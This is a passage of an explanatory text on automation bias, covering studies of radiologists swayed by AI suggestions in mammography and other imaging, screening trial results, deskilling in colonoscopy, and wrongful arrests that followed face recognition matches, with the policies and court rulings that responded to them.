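In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means no finding, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding, and 4 and 5 increasing suspicion of cancer. A wrong category can change a woman's care, because women in category 3 usually return for another scan within months and women in category 4 usually have a biopsy.

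The researchers controlled the suggestions. All ten in the first set were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the second set named the wrong category.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
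| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. They still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

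The researchers chose an error rate of 30% for the second set so that they would have enough errors to study, so these percentages don't estimate what happens in hospitals. Based on the very experienced group's figures, radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 71% with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 82% with one that is wrong 2% of the time. Radiologists might also follow a different share of wrong suggestions in practice. They might check more carefully when a real patient is involved, or less carefully when they see an error once a month instead of every few minutes.

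The experiment also had no condition in which the radiologists worked without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. It therefore can't show how many of the wrong ratings they would have given anyway, or how much the correct suggestions helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

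### False alarms and missed findings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look at brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from real software and once unaided. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

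When the three inexperienced radiologists rated these falsely marked places without the software, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm. With the software, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number of certain ratings fell less, from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both times.

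That last result seems to contradict the mammography experiment, but three people are too few to show that experts are immune to wrong suggestions. The tasks also differed. An expert can look at a marked vessel and recognise a loop, whereas choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can more easily change the decision.

Radiologists may follow up a false alarm without believing it. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. They would then be relying on the system without trusting it, a distinction described at the start, and improving their judgement would not prevent this.

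Missed findings may be more dangerous than false marks, because a false mark at least prompts a second look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at slightly fewer places per second.

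The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy mammograms that the product had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without AI. The product scored each mark out of 100, and one reason for the improvement may be that readers found low scores reassuring. In one published example, the false marks scored 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly reported a finding fell from six to two.

A system can also change radiologists' decisions by pulling them towards its own threshold. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 758 old screening mammograms. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, but the readers did not know the proportion. They read all the images without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software. An earlier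 study had set the software's threshold so that its specificity, the share of healthy women it clears, matched that of an average screening radiologist.

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

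The radiologists in the study evidently sensed that cancer was common and became quicker to report it. The software was set to report cancer less readily, and using it moved them back towards that setting. With the software, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed before. In the individual readings, before the radiologists conferred, they changed 168 answers from "suspicious" to "healthy" and only six the other way. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 were wrong. Some of these changes would probably have occurred without the software, since radiologists don't always give the same answer when they read the same case six weeks later.

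The net loss of 23 cancers can't be applied to ordinary screening, where radiologists already work close to the software's threshold. The finding matters more for hospitals that let software sort mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists, because cancer is then more common on the high-risk list than radiologists are used to. The increase may be small. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer and software removes half of all the women from the list as low-risk, the rate among the rest rises only to 0.8%.

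### Explanations, warnings and reading first

Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. Tests of such measures have had mixed results. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 92 radiologists, who each rated 15 mammography examinations. The system gave one suggestion per breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong.

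In the first experiment, some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and some could open a heat map and a list of the features said to have influenced the suggestion. In the second, everyone had all the explanations, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. Radiologists in every group tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. Neither the explanations nor the video about pitfalls overcame this tendency. With 92 people in seven groups, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit, but a strong one should have been visible.

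A later experiment was more favourable to heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI suggestions, and with both suggestions and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. The radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding in half of these cases, and in the other half they decided first and could then revise their decision.

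| When the radiologist saw the wrong suggestion | Led astray, suggestion only | Led astray, suggestion and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After deciding | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Reading the image first made a difference of only about two points, which could easily be due to chance because each figure is based on 180 decisions. Radiologists who had already reached the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the system suggested a different one.

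Heat maps halved the rate, but there are two reasons to doubt that they would do so in a hospital. The session with heat maps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. The researchers also altered the category but apparently not the heat map, which came from the real software, so a mismatch between the two could have revealed that the suggestion was false. When software makes a mistake on its own, its heat map usually comes from the same faulty computation and may make the mistake look more convincing.

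Radiologists who change their minds after seeing a suggestion may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists, who had read each image before seeing the AI's suggestion, why they revised their ratings. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and in about as many they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence and not the BI-RADS category, the main reason was trust in the AI.

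General training in AI does not seem to be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with such training still followed wrong advice from a language model.

The most promising approach is to hide the suggestion from the radiologist during the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a meeting where radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman, even if neither reader had found anything. The AI could therefore add cases to the discussion but could not lead a reader to dismiss a finding. This combination detected more cancers than two radiologists alone. Automation bias can still arise at the meeting, and the arrangement doesn't reduce the number of readings unless the AI replaces one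 of the two radiologists.

### Results from real screening

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, commercial software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

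About nine in ten mammograms needed only one reader, so 1,000 women required about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This accounts for nearly all the work saved. The table combines the trial's final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), with earlier results that Sánchez collects.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
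|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that the readers overlooked and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did so, but it did not show that AI support was better.

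The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of it may come from overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or $6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5\%$ with AI, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it just as dangerous ones do. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be overdiagnosed.

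Some evidence suggests that the additional cancers mattered. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Studies elsewhere found similar results, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it, with about the same share of women recalled in both groups. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, detection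 rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 with AI support.

### How a system can mislead radiologists and still help

MASAI measured the combined result of software and radiologists. It did not record how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer, so the trial could have succeeded despite a good deal of automation bias. Whether the harm from that bias outweighs the software's benefit depends mainly on how often the software is wrong.

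Let $a$ be the share of cancers that the software marks, $g$ the rise in the radiologist's sensitivity on those cancers, and $h$ the fall in sensitivity on the cancers the software misses. The overall change is

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,h$$

In Chen's experiment, sensitivity fell by $h = 32$ points on cancers the software did not mark. Suppose sensitivity rises by ten points on the cancers it does mark. If the software marks 90% of cancers, overall sensitivity rises by $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 32 = 5.8$ points. If it marks only 26 out of 40, as in the experiment, overall sensitivity falls by 4.7 points. The gain and the loss are equal when the software marks about 76% of cancers.

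In the brain-scan study, the inexperienced radiologists who were easily swayed by false marks also found every aneurysm with the software's help, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the change was not statistically significant. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

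Software that helps radiologists on average can still harm their performance on images where it does worse than usual. If it marks only half of the cancers on images from an unfamiliar scanner, perhaps because it learned a shortcut like those in the chest X-ray classifiers, the same formula gives a loss of 11 points on those images compared with reading them without the software. A hospital that looked only at its overall detection rate might not notice.

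### Whether regular use weakens the skill

A radiologist can catch the software's errors only if they can find cancers without it. The best-known evidence that regular use of such software erodes this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that outlines suspicious spots on the screen during the examination can help doctors find them. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

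Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after Polish hospitals introduced AI software. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed at the hospitals could have contributed to the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, gave this reason for not concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

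A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

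| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a decline from 28% to about 23%.

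The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. If so, it may reflect a habit of searching less widely more than a loss of knowledge. Pedersen's team cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on, which resembles what Chen's team saw with mammograms. Even a temporary decline would matter in a hospital that uses the software every day, because its doctors would never work without it long enough to recover.

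Beginners may respond differently, since they have less skill to lose and can learn from the marks. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain much of the result.

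### Monitoring after approval

By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,400 medical devices that use AI, most commonly in radiology, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026). After approval, manufacturers in the United States and the European Union must report serious incidents, and the EU also requires them to collect data on how their devices perform in use.

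Incident reports work best for devices that visibly break. When a radiologist agrees with software that has overlooked a tumour, the result looks like any other missed cancer. To connect the miss to the software, someone has to discover the cancer later, go back to the old mammogram, and check what the software had shown. Even then, no one can tell from a single case whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the software.

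The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight. It also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. The experiment with warning videos suggests that awareness alone will do little to reduce that bias.

Much of the monitoring therefore falls to hospitals, which can repeat the local tests described earlier. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software properly. Elnaeem points out that US rules let manufacturers make certain pre-agreed changes that can alter a product's performance, so updates also need attention.

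Screening programmes already count recalls and detected cancers, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recommend watching these figures closely once AI is in use. A change in radiologists' willingness to recall women can show up in them within months. Missed cancers take longer to appear. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers among them at MASAI's standard rate, and would have to wait two years to count them all. Chance can move that number up or down by 12, so a 20% increase, or seven more cancers, would not stand out in a single year.

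Besides these figures, a hospital needs to know what its radiologists thought before they saw the software's output. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether they are following wrong suggestions. Pesapane's team recommends recording this first impression and using disagreements between radiologist and software for teaching. Reading the images before seeing the output did little to prevent bias in the team's experiment, but the record would let a hospital count how often its radiologists gave up a correct answer, and on which kinds of images.

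## Face recognition matches that led to wrongful arrests

A police officer who checks a face recognition match by eye cannot first form an independent opinion, as a radiologist can before looking at software's marks on a scan, because the software chose the photograph for its resemblance to the face in the surveillance footage. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, reports 15 known cases in the United States, including his, in which police arrested the wrong person after a face recognition search. News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police* (2026) reports a higher count from his lawyers, more than two dozen people since 2019. The true number is unknown because a case usually becomes public only if the accused person learns that police ran a search.

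### How a search ranks a database

The officer starts with a probe image, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software finds the face, turns it into an embedding, which the industry calls a template, and compares it with the stored template of every photograph in a database. A common measure of similarity between two templates $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

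The software then ranks the photographs by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

Without a similarity threshold, a face recognition search ranks someone first even if the culprit isn't in the database. A threshold can leave the list of candidates empty, but police often set a low one or none because they expect to review the candidates themselves.

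Some products convert the similarity score to a percentage, and a "93% match" is easy to misread as a 93% probability that the two photographs show the same person. That probability also depends on the size of the database and how likely the culprit is to be in it, which a comparison of two faces does not take into account.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. On a phone that compares a face with its owner's, such an error would hardly ever occur. A search of 10 million faces makes 10 million comparisons, so on average it returns

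$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

false candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting none is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. FACES, a database that a Florida sheriff's office runs for nearly 200 agencies, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the same error rate, a search of it would return about 38 false matches.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database of 10 million, and a 90% chance that the search finds him if he is. Searches would then return an average of 0.45 true candidates and 10 false ones, so only about 4% of the candidates would be the culprit. The first candidate is more likely to be right than the others, because true matches tend to score highest. A stricter threshold that allowed one false match per 100 million comparisons would cut the false candidates to 0.1 per search, but it would also discard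 more true matches, especially those from bad photographs.

### What the NIST tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests of face recognition. In a 2019 report on searches, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of mugshot searches among 12 million people. This figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. In 1,000 searches with equally good photographs, half of them for people who are not in the database, such an algorithm would rank the right person first in nearly all of the 500 searches for people who are in it and an innocent person first in the other 500. About half of its top candidates would be wrong, even though it is 99.9% accurate by the usual measure.

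With good photographs, a score threshold would remove most of those innocent people, because lookalikes usually score well below true matches. Fewer details distinguish one person from another in a poor photograph, such as a blurred side view, so the true match scores lower and many strangers score about as high.

William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies collected NIST's results on image quality in *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (2020). One leading algorithm had an error rate of 0.1% on mugshots and 9.3% on photographs taken "in the wild", where people might look away from the camera or stand in shadow. In a 2017 test on video, the best algorithm identified 94.4% of passengers at a boarding gate. At a sports venue, leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87% of people, depending on where the camera was. Newer algorithms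 are more accurate, so these figures are better evidence of how much conditions matter than of current error rates.

Police databases consist mostly of driving-licence photographs and mugshots, for which people face the camera in good light, while surveillance stills come from cameras mounted high on a wall. A test that compares mugshots with mugshots therefore leaves out the distribution shift that police searches usually involve. The Record reports that Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces collected from the internet, warns on its website that a poor probe image can reduce accuracy. The officer who runs the search can see this problem, unlike a slight difference in contrast from an unfamiliar scanner.

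False match rates also differ between demographic groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100, according to a second 2019 report by Grother and his NIST colleagues, which tested 189 algorithms. On US mugshots, the rates were highest for Native Americans and elevated for Black and Asian people, and they were generally higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China gave few false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training images are part of the cause. Some search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so a police force can reduce the problem by choosing its software carefully.

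False matches occur mostly between people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry, so the number of false candidates in a search depends on how many people in the database share those traits with the person being searched for. Black Americans are overrepresented in mugshot databases. Everyone wrongly arrested in the first six US cases to become public was Black. White people are also at risk. Police were looking for a white man when they arrested Dillon.

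### Angela Lipps and the North Dakota bank fraud

FOX 32 Chicago's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that someone used a fake US Army ID to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota in April and May 2025. Police in West Fargo ran a Clearview search that returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Elizabethton, Tennessee. They passed her name to detectives in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating similar frauds.

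Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said the match had identified only a potential suspect. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, he said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photographs as well as a photo ID. They also assumed that this was the ID used in a Fargo fraud on 9 May. The match was therefore weaker evidence about the woman on Fargo's cameras than the detectives believed, because the photograph on a fake ID may not show the person using it.

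A detective compared the face recognition match with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media. US Marshals arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, during the frauds, but no detective interviewed her in any depth until 19 December, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. Prosecutors dropped the charges within days of that interview.

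Reports differ on how long she spent in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) both say six months, while other accounts say 108 days. The 108 days cover only her time in the Tennessee jail, from her arrest to her transfer on 30 October. She then spent 54 or 55 days in custody in North Dakota, depending on whether the dismissal came on 23 or 24 December, as reports give both dates. The total is 162 or 163 days, a little over five months.

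The software does not account for all of that time. Fargo police say they first learned on 5 December that Lipps was in custody, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing*. Zibolski maintained that the detectives had taken steps beyond the match and had probable cause, the legal standard for a warrant, and noted that a prosecutor had reviewed the case. None of these people seems to have asked for the bank records before the arrest.

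Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match* reports that when Fargo police eventually sent their surveillance images to the state's intelligence centre, analysts there returned other possible suspects. This is unsurprising, since different searches for the same face can easily produce different lookalikes.

MPR News (2026) reports that Zibolski admitted his department had made errors but did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open. His interim successor told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might bring the charges again. Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, so no court has yet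 decided whether the police violated her rights.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The rest of this account comes from Dillon's lawsuit, except where another source is named. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent them to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search.

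O'Connell recorded the answer in notes as a 93% match to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. News4Jax reports that police described the result as a 93% match. The sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored, and O'Connell apparently did not ask.

O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon's. She had been on duty on the night of the incident but busy with other work. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. O'Connell requested a search of licence plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after.

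The plate search was weak evidence, since a car may not pass a reader and a suspect can travel by other means. The manager had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, and this should have counted for much more, because someone living 300 miles away could hardly be one. Footage from the man's earlier visits might also have shown his face clearly, and if he had ordered through the restaurant's app, as Dillon's lawyers believe, the payment records could have identified him. O'Connell requested neither the footage nor the records, and his warrant application left out the manager's remark, the phone call and the plate search.

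A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The city told News From The States that it does not comment on pending litigation.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, in a car theft investigation, after a search followed by a photo lineup. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom the same office wrongly arrested. He lost $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time.

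### Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky

After somebody tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky, a face search led Detective Ryan Kilmer to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone and did not properly verify his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

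In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settles how the law would treat an arrest of this kind but not what Kilmer did.

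### Why a second look adds so little

In each of these cases, evidence unrelated to anyone's face would have helped clear the suspect, but police mostly relied on looking at the face again. A detective who compares the top candidate with a surveillance still will see a resemblance, because the software selected that candidate from millions of faces for its similarity to the image.

Police normally build a photo lineup by surrounding the suspect with "fillers", innocent people who look somewhat like the suspect. If the suspect came from a face search, he was chosen because he looks like the culprit, while the fillers were chosen because they look like him. He is therefore likely to be the best match for the witness's memory even if he is innocent. The ACLU says witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 cases it knows of.

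A lineup identification can be much weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate is the culprit, or odds of 1 to 9, and that witnesses pick the culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 5% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability to 57%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 14%, even if the witness is equally certain.

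Experience with face recognition software does not necessarily make people better at checking its matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants looked for a target among the candidates returned by a real passport system. Students made errors on more than half of the trials with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. But the ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% on simulated searches even for professional examiners.

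Seeing an algorithm's decision also affects how people judge whether two faces match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs had a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the same or different. The label shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of whether the volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person.

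The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before. The label had changed how much resemblance they required, much as mammography software shifted radiologists' thresholds towards its own. This suggests that telling officers to look more carefully would not solve the problem. In three earlier experiments by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), people also became less accurate when the label on a pair was wrong. Neither study tested detectives or used lookalikes from a database of millions, which would probably be harder to reject than the experimental pairs.

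The simplest remedy is to have someone compare the faces without knowing what the software returned. But a lookalike could fool that person too, so the check needs to include evidence other than the face, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Many US police departments have a policy that a match is only an investigative lead. Under Jacksonville Beach's order, officers must make their own identification and must not act solely on the result of a FACES search. Florence has a similar rule, according to Osorio's lawsuit, and Kilmer broke it if Osorio's account is correct.

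In the Jacksonville Beach case, O'Connell had a match and a witness, so he could argue that he had not acted "solely" on the software. The order did not specify what counted as corroboration, how good the probe image had to be, or what officers had to tell a judge. A department can therefore comply with a lead-only policy while using the match both as a lead and as the basis for a lineup.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition system falsely matched him to a shop's surveillance footage. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) opens with his case. Williams sued, and under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a lineup. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors and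 an audit of earlier cases in which police used a match to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the settlement for four years. By Dillon's account, the case against him consisted of a match and a lineup, so the Detroit rule would have prevented his arrest.

US courts have not generally adopted the Detroit rule. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. A face recognition search had returned her photograph, and the victim had then picked her from a lineup. The judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The ACLU had argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that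 lineups built around a match are suggestive. The Kentucky ruling is compatible with the Woodruff decision because it concerns a match without corroboration and leaves open whether a lineup is enough corroboration.

Fargo changed its rules after the Lipps case. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that a temporary directive in March 2026 required a commander's approval for every search and barred detectives from using other police departments' systems. The permanent policy, Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adds training and a monthly review of searches and case outcomes. The review could give the department a record of how often its matches are wrong, which few police forces have.

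The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. The Cabinet also asks departments to set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but lets them choose the percentage. The requirement can exclude bad algorithms, but a good one may still fail on a phone photograph of a computer screen.

Other safeguards depend on judges and defence lawyers knowing about the search. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must give defendants information about the face recognition tools used in their cases (Knapp, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*). Disclosure before an arrest matters more, because a judge who reads only "93% match" has no reason to ask about the photograph. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, complained that a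 search warrant application in Cleveland had presented a detective's inference as fact.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further on paper. It classes systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, so the same human oversight requirements apply to them as to medical AI. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a search of recorded footage. These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet has applied since 2 February 2025.

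EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The rule may also help less than it seems to, because both checkers see the same resemblance and will tend to make the same mistake. If each accepts a lookalike 40% of the time, both would accept him 16% of the time if their errors were independent. Because their errors are related, the true figure lies between 16% and 40%.

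### The police case for the technology

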